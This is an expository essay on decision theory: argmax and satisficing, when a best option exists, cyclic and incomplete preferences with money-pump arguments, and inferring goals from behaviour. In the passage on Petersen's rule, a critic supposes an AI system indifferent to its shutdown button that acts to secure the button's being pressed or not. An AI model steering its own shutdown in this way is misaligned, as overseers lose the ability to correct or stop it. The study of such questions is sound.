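# Best and Good Enough: Whether "Best" Can Be Defined for an Agent, and When Argmax Falls Short of Heuristic Search

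## What argmax says and what it leaves out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it cannot be sure how any of them will turn out. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The standard rule is to score each option by how good its results are likely to be, then take the one with the highest score. Mathematicians call that option the *argmax*, short for "argument of the maximum".

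The argmax rule can be hard to follow. Some sets of options have no highest scorer, others have one that no computer could find in a reasonable time, and the score may be a poor measure of what the agent wants. In practice, agents therefore often settle for an option that is good enough. Whether settling is a compromise or sometimes the better policy depends partly on evidence and partly on what people mean by "best".

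### The expression and its parts

In symbols, the rule is:

```
a* = argmax E[U(a)],   over all a in A
```

`A` is the set of options the agent chooses among, which may be acts, plans or programs, and `a` is any one of them. `U` is the stated objective, the function someone has written down to score results. Decision theorists usually call its values utilities. `E` means the expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The argmax, written `a*`, is the option with the highest expected value, whereas "max" would return that value itself.

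*Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (2013) defines the ideal decision as the action with the greatest expected utility, an average calculated from a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each pairing of an action with a state. In *Probability Estimation in Face of Irrelevant Information* (2013), an agent arranges these pairings in a "decision matrix" with a row for each action and a column for each state. The agent in the paper's example can drive on a freeway, drive on city roads, walk, or send by mail. Suppose this agent must get a parcel across town, traffic is clear with probability 0.7 and jammed with probability 0.3, and deliveries score from 0 to 100.

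| Option | Clear traffic (0.7) | Jammed traffic (0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| City roads | 80 | 50 | 71 |
| Walk | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Mail | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The freeway's expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, the highest in the last column, so the freeway is the argmax. It also scores worst of the four options if there is a jam. An agent that takes the freeway and gets stuck has still chosen the argmax, because the rule ranks options by the score the agent can expect beforehand.

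Small changes to the inputs can change which option is best. If the probability of a jam rises above 0.4, city roads become better than the freeway, and above five in six, walking is best. At exactly 0.4, the two roads tie at 68, so the argmax is a set of two options. Ties raise problems of their own, as do option sets with no best member.

The choice also depends on the rule used to reduce each row to one number. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists the expected-value rule and a more cautious one, max-min, under which the agent picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In the parcel table, that option is walking.

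The best option also depends on the choice of `U`, even when the available solutions are the same. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) describes a choice between a guaranteed 55-move solution and a gamble that yields either 10 moves or 90. If the odds were even, the gamble would average 50 moves, and an agent that cared only about the average would take it. A decision-maker who dreads the 90-move result gets a higher expected utility from the guaranteed 55, although 55 is merely "good enough" as a count of moves. Another who is desperate for a short solution should gamble.

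All of the inputs come from outside the expression. *Probability Estimation in Face of Irrelevant Information* says that each row of its matrix usually stands for a complex plan of many steps, that the model ignores the problem of working those steps out, and that the utilities are given in advance. The rows may also be incomplete. Simon distinguished the options objectively open to an agent from the smaller set the agent considers. If nobody had thought of the freeway, the argmax over the remaining three rows would be city roads, and the arithmetic would not show that a better row was missing. A wrong entry can also lead to the wrong choice. If the freeway in clear traffic should score 85 instead of 100, the freeway's true expected score is 65.5, and the agent has picked the second-best option while believing it was the best.

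### The loop, and why it is a different thing from the expression

For a short list of options there is an obvious way to find the argmax:

```
best = none
highest = minus infinity
for each option a in A:
    score = E[U(a)]
    if score > highest:
        best = a
        highest = score
return best
```

If the loop takes the options in the parcel problem in the order mail, walk, city roads, freeway, it holds each one in turn (30, 55, 71, 76) and returns the freeway. Any other order gives the same result after the same four calculations.

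The expression is a specification of which option counts as the answer, and the loop is a procedure for finding one. When the two roads tie at 68, both satisfy the specification, but the loop returns the one it scored first because it replaces its current choice only when another option scores strictly higher. Other procedures meet the same specification with less work. An agent that knows mail can never score above 40 can skip that row once it has scored the freeway, and its answer is just as certain.

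A specification can also be clear even when the obvious procedure for carrying it out is impractical. Game theory defines the best move in chess by the minimax rule, which assumes the strongest possible reply at every turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon pointed out that applying this rule in full would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The rule still defines the best move, but it doesn't help a player with limited time find it.

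Economists have often worked with the specification alone. Milton Friedman defended models in which people behave *as if* they maximized utility, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a model makes no claim about how anybody reaches a decision. Simon was interested in how people decide, which these models leave out. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), separates theories of how to decide from theories of what to decide. It counts the management science of his day, which needed methods that a real computer could run on real data, among the theories of how to decide.

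A designer needs both, and the specification comes first. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Defining a Solution*, advises deciding what would count as a solution before considering a computer. In its example, someone tells a robot to take all the trash to the garbage can. If the robot cannot reliably tell trash from everything else, the only way to guarantee that all the trash is gone may be to remove everything in the room, which is not what the person wanted.

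### Best, good enough, and the searches for each

An option is best if it is at least as good as every other option in the set. In the parcel table, the freeway is best. An option is good enough if it meets a stated threshold or lies in a stated top fraction of the set. With a threshold of 70, both roads are good enough, and they also make up the top half of the set.

An agent can confirm that city roads score at least 70 from one row of the table, but to confirm that the freeway is best, it must know something about every row. Simon drew a parallel with linear programming, a method for planning under limits on resources such as labor and steel. Planners distinguish finding a feasible plan, one that respects all the limits, from finding the optimal plan among the feasible ones. Requiring the pay-off to exceed some amount adds one more limit, and once a plan meets it, the planner doesn't need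 to check whether a better plan exists.

Satisficing is a search that uses that easier check. The agent examines options until one meets its threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, and takes that option. Suppose the aspiration level is 70 and the agent looks at mail, then city roads. It rejects mail, which scores 30, and accepts city roads, which score 71, without ever scoring the freeway. If it had looked at the freeway first, it would have taken the best option but could not have known it was the best. With an aspiration level of 80, it would have examined all four options and accepted none. Simon let the level fall in such cases, and much of any full satisficing rule concerns how the level should change.

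Simon developed the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. He saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do these computations, or that they could. He wanted a kind of rational choice that fits the information and computing power that people and other organisms have.

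As specifications, maximizing and satisficing are closer than they sound. If we replace the scores in the parcel table with 1 for any option that reaches 70 and 0 for the rest, the argmax of the new objective is the pair of roads, which is exactly the set of good-enough options. Simon used two-valued pay-offs of this kind. The remaining differences are whether the objective counts a gain from 71 to 76 and whether the procedure stops at the first success. The two are also easy to combine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the designer of a machine-learning classifier might maximize accuracy while setting aspiration levels for the false-positive rate, coverage and running time.

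An exact search returns an optimal option with a proof that none is better. The loop above is exact because it checks every option, and the version that skips mail based on a known upper limit is exact too. A heuristic search looks for high-scoring options without guaranteeing that it will find the best. One of the simplest draws two of the four delivery options at random and keeps the better one. It finds the freeway half the time.

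Heuristic search differs from satisficing. A heuristic search may have no threshold and keep trying to improve until its time runs out. Satisficing can guarantee that the option it returns meets the threshold.

An algorithm can guarantee a solution close to the best without guaranteeing the best one. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an approximately optimal solution as one whose quality is close to the best obtainable, such as a robot's route within 10% of the shortest distance. Only some algorithms guarantee this, and for certain tasks the guarantee is as hard to get as the optimum. The usual measure of closeness is the optimality gap, the difference between an option's score and the best possible score. City roads score 5 points less than the freeway, a gap of 6.6%. Percentages suit distances and costs, which have a natural zero, better than they suit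 utilities. Adding 100 to every delivery score would leave each comparison between options unchanged but cut the percentage gap to 2.8%.

A proof of optimality also applies only to the problem given to the search. Simon gave an example from his own work on factory scheduling, where a company has to balance the cost of changing its output against the cost of holding stock. The full problem required too much computation, so he and his colleagues assumed that all the costs were quadratic (rising with the square of the deviation), which made the optimal rule linear and easy to calculate. The result was optimal for the simplified factory and, at best, satisfactory for the real one. A manager can instead use a more realistic model and accept a satisfactory solution to it. Simon judged that neither approach is better in general.

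### Three questions in the word "best"

A dispute over whether an agent should "choose the best" may depend on whether a best option exists. The parcel problem has one because it has four options and a number for each. A set may have no best option if it is endless or includes two options that the agent has no way to rank.

It may instead be about whether some *agent* is best. Compare an agent that always runs the full loop with one that always scores two options and keeps the better. The first never does worse on a single parcel when scoring is free, but the second handles twice as many parcels for the same effort. To rank them, we must decide which tasks count, what machine each agent runs on and how to trade quality against speed. Simon noted that judging whether one decision procedure is more rational than another usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. An agent could rank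 first by such a criterion and still often miss the best option.

The dispute may instead be about whether searching for the best option leaves the agent better off than some other search would. It might not, even when the best option exists and the agent can find it. Suppose that scoring an option reduces the agent's payoff, and that an agent using satisficing or random sampling encounters the four options in random order.

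| Procedure | Options scored (average) | Score of the choice (average) | Net, at 1 point per option scored | Net, at 3 points per option scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 4 | 76 | 72 | 64 |
| Satisficing, aspiration level 70 | 1.7 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Better of two random options | 2 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Satisficing, aspiration level 20 | 1 | 58 | 57 | 55 |

When the deduction for scoring each option is small, the full loop wins narrowly. When the deduction is 3 points per option, the loop drops to third place, behind even the random pair. The aspiration level of 70 does well largely because it is just below the two highest scores, which an agent new to the problem would not know. With an aspiration level of 20, the same procedure accepts the first option it examines and comes last under both deductions.

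## When a set of options has a best member

Every option in the parcel problem has a score, but many agents have no scores and can only compare options two at a time. We write `x R y` to mean that x is at least as good as y. If `x R y` holds and `y R x` does not, the agent strictly prefers x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. This section takes the agent's ranking as given and does not address where the comparisons come from.

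### Finite sets and ties

A finite, non-empty set has a best option if the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any x and y, `x R y` or `y R x` or both. Transitive means that if `x R y` and `y R z`, then `x R z`. An agent can find a best option by running the loop from the parcel problem with these comparisons in place of scores. Completeness ensures that every comparison has a result. Transitivity ensures that each new favorite is at least as good as everything the previous favorite had beaten. The option left at the end is therefore at least as good as all the others.

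A complete ranking needs only to be free of cycles to have a best option, according to a result by the economist Amartya Sen cited in *Optimization and Beyond* (Jitendranath, 2024). A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that leads back to where it began. But when this is the only condition met, going through the options once may miss the best one. Suppose someone prefers one lump of sugar in coffee to two, and two to three, but is indifferent between one and three. One lump is best. If this person starts with three lumps and first compares three with one, they find a tie and keep three. They then switch to two, and the search ends there although one was better.

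A set can have several best options, as the parcel problem does when the two roads tie. The best option is unique if the agent is never indifferent between two options. When the options lie on a continuous scale, such as an amount to spend, the best one is also unique if the score reaches a highest point and is strictly concave, meaning its graph always bends downward. The agent does equally well with any of the tied options, but a program still needs a rule for picking one.

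### Cycles

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate with a choice of three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A because $1,000 is too much to give up. Every contract is worse than one of the others, so none is best. A search that switches whenever the candidate prefers the next contract to the current one returns C if it takes them in the order A, B, C. In the order B, C, A it returns A, and in the order C, A, B it returns B.

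A dean who knows these preferences can profit from them. He charges the candidate $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. The candidate is back at the original contract and $60 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Gustafsson grants that a candidate who knows all three offers in advance can escape by stopping at C, so he constructs a scheme that works even with foresight. The candidate again holds A. The dean first offers to go away for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers C. The candidate prefers C to A, so would accept C at the last step. Refusing B therefore leads to C, and the candidate prefers B to C, so would accept B. Refusing to pay the fee therefore leads to B. The candidate prefers A to B even after a small fee, so pays to keep a contract they could have kept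 for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational.

Jitendranath is less troubled by cycles, and proposes that the agent treat all the options in the cycle as equally good and pick any of them. The candidate would then get a contract but would still prefer another one.

### Endless sets and the ever-better wine

An infinite set may have no best option even when the ranking is complete and transitive. The standard guarantee that a best option exists is the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous score reaches its highest value on any non-empty compact set. A score is continuous if tiny changes to an option change its score only slightly. A set of numbers is compact if it stays within finite limits and includes its end points.

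Choosing how much water to pour into a one-liter jug meets these conditions if any amount from zero to one liter is allowed and the score is the amount poured. The best choice is one liter. If the amount must be *less* than a liter, the set lacks its end point, and for every allowed amount there is a slightly larger one. If the jug has no limit, the set is unbounded, and again no amount is best. The same is true if a completely full jug tips over and scores zero, which makes the score discontinuous. A best option can still exist when the conditions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

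For example, an endless list in which option `n` scores `1 − 1/n` has no best option, because the next one always scores higher. The scores begin 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and rise toward a limit of 1, which no option reaches. But for any margin `e` above zero, every option from number `1/e` onward scores within `e` of the limit. With a margin of 0.01, option 100 is good enough because it scores 0.99.

The philosopher John Pollock turned this pattern into a puzzle in his 1983 paper *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?*, excerpted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. When should we drink it? Suppose the drinker is immortal, the wine scores `1 − 1/n` on day `n`, and never drinking it scores 0. Whatever day the drinker chooses, the next would be better. But a drinker who waits whenever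 tomorrow's wine will be better never opens the bottle, which is worse than opening it on any day after the first.

Because the score has an upper limit, the drinker can avoid this by accepting a score close to it. Opening the bottle on day 100 gives up at most 0.01. If the wine scored `n` on day `n`, there would be no upper limit to approach, and the drinker would have to set a threshold instead. Under the original scoring, if the drinker has a 1% chance of dying each day, the expected score peaks at about 0.81, with days 10 and 11 tied for best.

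In a version with money that Gustafsson discusses, someone offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades, but an agent who accepts every offer must return it all and pay a penalty. Each trade looks worth accepting, which seems to show that even ordinary preferences can be exploited. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer, because the agent would then foresee the penalty and refuse the first one. He tentatively suggests walking away at the start, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary. But an agent who stopped at the thousandth offer would be richer, so arbitrariness seems a weak reason to take nothing.

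### Best and maximal options

A small set can also lack a best option because the agent's ranking is incomplete. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and may still prefer neither if a dollar is added to the egg. If the choice were between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one pot would make the agent prefer it. The agent is indifferent between the pots but has what philosophers call a preferential gap between the egg and the album, because it ranks neither at least as high as the other. On Gustafsson's account, the agent has a gap only if this would still be true after it had compared the two options.

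An agent with preferential gaps has no `U` to put into the argmax formula, because no single utility function can represent its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, and the agent could not prefer one to the other. These preferences violate completeness, one of the four conditions in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on when an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

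Such an agent can still rule some options out:

```
x is best in A       if  x R y for every y in A
x is maximal in A    if  no y in A is strictly preferred to x
```

Every best option is maximal. When the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also best, but when it is incomplete, an option can be maximal without being best. Suppose someone has three job offers and considers one job at least as good as another only if it scores at least as well on both salary and free time.

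| Job | Salary | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 8 | 3 |
| School | 5 | 7 |
| Shop | 4 | 6 |

The school is better than the shop on both counts, so the shop is ruled out. The law firm pays more than the school but leaves less free time, so neither is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, and no job is best. Gray's course slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, give a starker example with the same structure, in which the options are to save a human life, win a sum of money, or win a larger sum. Someone who won't rank money against a life can still reject the smaller sum.

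In a finite set, maximal options are easier to guarantee than best ones. Jitendranath cites another of Sen's theorems, that a ranking without cycles guarantees a maximal option even if the ranking is incomplete.

### Choosing without a best option

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging the options. If rationality required a best option, someone with the three job offers would have no rational choice. Sen holds that a maximal option is enough. The story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two bales of hay because it cannot decide which is better, shows why this is appealing. Even if the ass cannot rank the bales, both are maximal, whereas starving is worse than either.

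Jitendranath rejects this solution. He argues that an agent whose ranking is too incomplete to yield a best option faces a truly hard choice, and that an option's being maximal does not justify choosing it. He draws support from the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose *Hard Choices* (1986) proposed a stricter test. Levi's agent has an unresolved conflict between several ways of scoring the options, and treats each scoring and every weighted average of the scorings as permissible. An option passes if it comes top under at least one permissible scoring.

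A fourth job shows how the two rules differ. Suppose a job at a bank scores 6 for salary and 4 for free time. The bank is maximal because it pays more than the school or the shop and leaves more free time than the law firm. Now let salary have weight `w` and free time weight `1 − w`. The law firm scores `3 + 5w`, the school `7 − 2w` and the bank `4 + 2w`. The law firm scores highest when `w` is above 4/7, the school scores highest when `w` is below 4/7, and the bank never does. Sen's rule therefore permits the bank, while Levi's excludes it.

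Levi's test gives more guidance, but it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. If the bank's free-time score were 6 instead of 4, the bank would lead when salary had 55% of the weight, with 6.0 against 5.9 for the school and 5.75 for the law firm. Yet the bank would still rank between the law firm and the school on both salary and free time. An agent that can only rank the jobs on each count therefore can't tell whether Levi's test excludes the bank.

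The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that cases like these are failures of comparison. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad artist, and we can imagine improving that artist in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. She argues that no tiny step could make this artist incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. The premise about tiny steps is open to doubt, since similar reasoning would show that adding grains of sand one at a time never makes a heap.

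There is also a dispute about whether such cases show a gap at all. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, considers someone who cannot rank a career as a clarinettist against a career in law. One standard reading is that the person's preferences are incomplete, and another is that they are indeterminate. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that examples built on small improvements need not pose a problem for rational choice, and suggest that a problem arises only if the ranking is complete. For example, an agent might treat the album as tied with both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, but prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Its ranking would then be complete but not transitive.

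### Trading down

The main argument against incomplete preferences is that they expose the agent to a money pump. Thornley credits a simple version to Chang. Suppose someone with the law firm's offer meets a recruiter who proposes two exchanges and announces both in advance.

1. The recruiter offers the school job in exchange for the law firm job. The person prefers neither, so accepting is permissible.
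2. The recruiter then offers the law firm job back with a salary score of 7.5 instead of 8. The person has no preference between that and the school job, so accepting is again permissible.

The person now has the same job at a lower salary. Neither exchange went against their preferences, but they are strictly worse off than when they started.

Nothing forced the person to accept either exchange, and Gustafsson agrees that this weakens the argument. He adds a principle of precaution, under which an agent should avoid a path that might end worse than what it can have now and could not end better. A person who follows this principle would refuse the recruiter's first exchange. But Gustafsson also describes a scheme in which following it leads to a loss. In that scheme, the person begins with the law firm's offer, and each fee is too small to settle the choice between the law firm and the school.

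| Stage | If the person accepts | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law firm, less one fee | Go to stage 2 |
| 2 | Law firm, less two fees | Go to stage 3 |
| 3 | School, no fee | Go to stage 4 |
| 4 | School, less one fee | Law firm, no fee |

At stage 4 the person might choose either option, so refusing at stage 3 risks ending with the school less a fee. Refusing also cannot lead to anything the person prefers to the school, so a cautious person would accept the school at stage 3. Stage 2 is then a choice between the law firm less two fees and the school, and the person might choose either. Refusing at stage 1 therefore risks paying two fees and cannot lead to anything the person prefers to paying one. The cautious person pays the fee at stage 1, although refusing all four times would have kept the law firm's offer for free.

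### A rule that blocks the loss, and its costs

Thornley replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Someone who gave up the law firm at full salary would then refuse it at a lower salary. In the four-stage scheme, the person can refuse every offer. At stage 4, the person will not accept the school with a fee, having already turned it down without one.

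Thornley also shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the trades in advance and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option only if the path ahead includes an outcome that is no worse, and it can take that outcome when it reaches the later choice. It can't strictly prefer a forbidden outcome to this one. Forbidden outcomes are worse than the option it gave up, so by transitivity the permitted outcome would be worse than that option too.

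The rule makes an agent's choices depend on its history. Suppose two people both have the school's offer and can swap it for the law firm at the lower salary. One never had the law firm's original offer and may accept. The other gave that offer up and must refuse, although both have the same preferences and the same options. Gustafsson objects that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, and that the original offer is now a sunk cost. He accepts that someone can stick to a plan without choosing against their preferences, but sees nothing irrational in abandoning it.

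That objection has force against anyone who says that rationality *requires* the rule. Thornley is disputing a narrower claim, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences because incomplete ones would leave them open to loss. To answer that claim, it is enough that such an agent could follow the rule and would have good reason to. The reply seems to succeed when the agent knows the trades in advance, but it is weaker when offers change without warning. If the school withdraws its job after the exchange, the rule still forbids taking the law firm job at the lower salary, even if that is now the best job available.

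Avoiding losses also doesn't ensure that an agent takes the gains on offer. Suppose the recruiter offers to swap the law firm job for the school job, and then the school job for the law firm job *with a bonus*. A person who trades only for something strictly better refuses the first swap and misses the bonus. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that aims to prevent both sure losses and missed sure gains by having the agent choose among whole plans. The drawback is that the agent must consider sequences of trades rather than one trade at a time. The rule's name recalls Strong Maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality requires neither complete nor transitive preferences.

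In the discussion of Petersen's post, a critic objected that once an agent commits to a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. The critic was thinking of an AI system designed to have no preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button. If the system's plan involved the button being pressed or not pressed, it might act to secure that result. Petersen replied that the agent's preferences remain incomplete because it might choose a different plan if it faced the same choice again. He agreed that this is not enough to make a system safe to shut down, and said that a shutdown proposal by Thornley adds requirements.

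Choices between gambles raise a further difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and anyone who takes the second box also gets a dollar. Both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album, so the extra dollar seems to make the second box better. But however the coin lands, the agent will have no preference between the first box's contents and the second's plus a dollar, which suggests that taking the first box is permissible. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent should prefer the box with the dollar.

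## Writing an objective for an agent whose goals are unclear

The contract and job offer examples above included a ranking, but many real agents have never worked one out. A customer who wants a vase delivered "quickly but safely" may not know how much delay to accept for a lower risk of breakage. A designer writing `U` for a delivery robot must infer that trade-off from the customer's answers or past behavior, or else assume one.

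### From preferences to a utility function

The standard way to get a utility function is to build it from preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows when this works. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions. The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive, as before, but now over gambles as well as certain results. It must also meet two conditions on how the agent ranks mixtures of options:

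- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves the agent's preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function `u` whose expected value ranks every gamble as the agent does.

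We can also use the last condition to measure `u`. We score delivery today as 100 and a lost parcel as 0, then ask the customer what chance of delivery today, with the parcel lost otherwise, would be exactly as good as certain delivery tomorrow. If the customer answers 0.8, delivery tomorrow scores 80.

The function is unique up to its scale and zero point. Doubling the three scores and adding 20 gives 220, 180 and 20, which rank all gambles in the same order. The preferences fix the ratios between differences. On either scale, moving delivery from tomorrow to today is worth a quarter as much as moving it from never to tomorrow. But the preferences give no common unit for comparing one customer's scores with another's.

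The theorem turns preferences into numbers, but it cannot supply preferences that the agent lacks. A customer who can only answer "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9" has not given the designer a single `u`. The customer may give an exact figure if pressed, but that figure may depend on how the designer asks. *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments on preference reversals, in which people's preferences between gambles change with the method of asking. For example, someone might choose one gamble but put a higher price on the one they turned down. On this view, people partly construct their preferences while answering.

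### What behavior can reveal

A designer can instead infer the goal from what the customer does, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Finding *some* function that the behavior maximizes is easy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use a function that gives 1 to the action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. Such a function exists for any fixed behavior.

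This works even for the job candidate who paid to swap contract A for C, C for B and B for A. If the outcomes are just the three contracts, no scores fit, because C would have to score above A, B above C and A above B. But if the outcomes also include the contract the candidate gave up, we can score each swap 1 and each refusal 0. Every swap then maximizes the candidate's score, even though the candidate loses $60 overall.

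Such a function doesn't help a designer, because writing it requires already knowing what the agent does in every situation, and no action counts as a mistake under it. If outcomes are described more coarsely, behavior can contradict the claim that an agent maximizes something, which makes the claim informative. But choosing the level of detail takes judgment. For example, a courier who takes the freeway on weekdays and city roads on Sundays looks inconsistent if outcomes are described only by road, but consistent if the description also includes the day.

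Even with sensible outcomes, an agent's behavior depends on both what it wants and how well it pursues that. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a way of behaving. For example, a courier who always takes the freeway, which is the fastest road, could be any of three very different kinds of courier.

| What the courier wants | How the courier chooses | Result |
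|---|---|---|
| Speed (reward R) | Takes the road with the highest reward | Freeway |
| Delay (reward −R) | Takes the road with the lowest reward | Freeway |
| Nothing (reward 0) | Takes the freeway out of habit, whatever the reward | Freeway |

The first two always match because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged, just as two minus signs cancel. The third matches because the planner ignores the reward. More observations would not separate the three, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The mistake could also be serious. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, without further assumptions, any policy for helping the agent risks at least half the largest possible regret.

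When several theories fit the same evidence, people often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the theory that a courier loves speed and the theory that the courier hates it are about equally simple. The theory that the courier acts from habit is also simple, because its program needs little beyond a description of the behavior.

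A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include facts about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a realistic account is longer, and their formal results assume a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. But the result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture, and it shows that we cannot tell from simplicity alone whether the courier likes speed.

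### Assumptions that help

The observer therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behavior itself. A common one is noisy rationality, under which the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value to the agent. Under this assumption, a courier who takes the freeway nine times in ten values it more than the alternative. This rules out a courier who wants delay, and also one who wants nothing, since that courier would choose roads at random.

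Noisy rationality works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If the courier takes the freeway every Friday, forgetting that it will be jammed, the method infers that the courier likes Friday traffic. Some researchers have modeled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred their strength along with the person's preferences. This can recover a goal that noisy rationality would miss, if the model includes the right bias.

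Another proposal treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computing power in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice and assumes that human goals roughly match evolution's, an assumption they reject. They note that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. If Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is right, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior alone.

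Looking inside the agent may also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. She might want money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both could explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell which goal she has by checking whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above half or below it. But the observer would have to be sure that the variable labeled as her chance of winning represents that, and a human brain has no such labels.

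### Targets in the movement of a system

In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Alex Flint looks for targets in how a whole system moves, without first dividing it into an agent and a world. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it. A building crew and its materials form such a system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it, and the finished house still matches the blueprint.

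Flint's computational example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce `(x² − 2)²`. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still reaches 1.414. For this program, the basin (the set of guesses that lead to 1.414) is smaller than Flint describes. He includes every number the computer can store, but changing the guess to −1 leads to −1.414, and changing it to 100 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last. To identify a system's goal, we therefore need to know which disturbances it can recover from.

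Flint suggests several ways to measure such systems. Robustness is the range and size of disturbances that a system can absorb. A ball rolling into a valley can recover from a push but not get past a barrier, whereas a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change would give the system a new target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot move a vase to a different place, but no tiny change makes the ball roll somewhere else. High retargetability suggests that the target is stored in some part of the system, where a designer might be able to find and read it.

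Flint contrasts his approach with Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of how unlikely a result at least as good would have been without the agent. If one in a thousand random arrangements of a room would be at least as tidy as the one we see, the tidy room counts as a one-in-a-thousand result. But the agent's own preferences define "good", so someone has to know the agent's goal before using the measure.

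Optimization does not yet have an accepted formal definition, according to the wiki page *Defining optimization*. A bottle cap is a difficult case because it greatly reduces the number of places the water in the bottle can go, yet few people would call it an optimizer. The page counts even simple systems that settle into a stable state as optimizers, and treats agents as a more interesting class.

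The larger problem for a designer is that a system can reliably return to a state that nobody in it wants. Someone who falls back into debt after every windfall is, in Flint's sense, moving toward a target despite disturbances. A designer who observes this learns where the person ends up, but still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's question of whether debt was the goal or a mistake.

### When a goal can be written as a reward

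Suppose the designer does know the goal and wants a program to learn to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that maximizing expected total reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes".

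Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is always a reward that expresses the goal. The designer can set the reward for each step to the change in `u`, the utility of the history so far. But `u` may depend on everything in that history, so calculating the reward may require a complete record.

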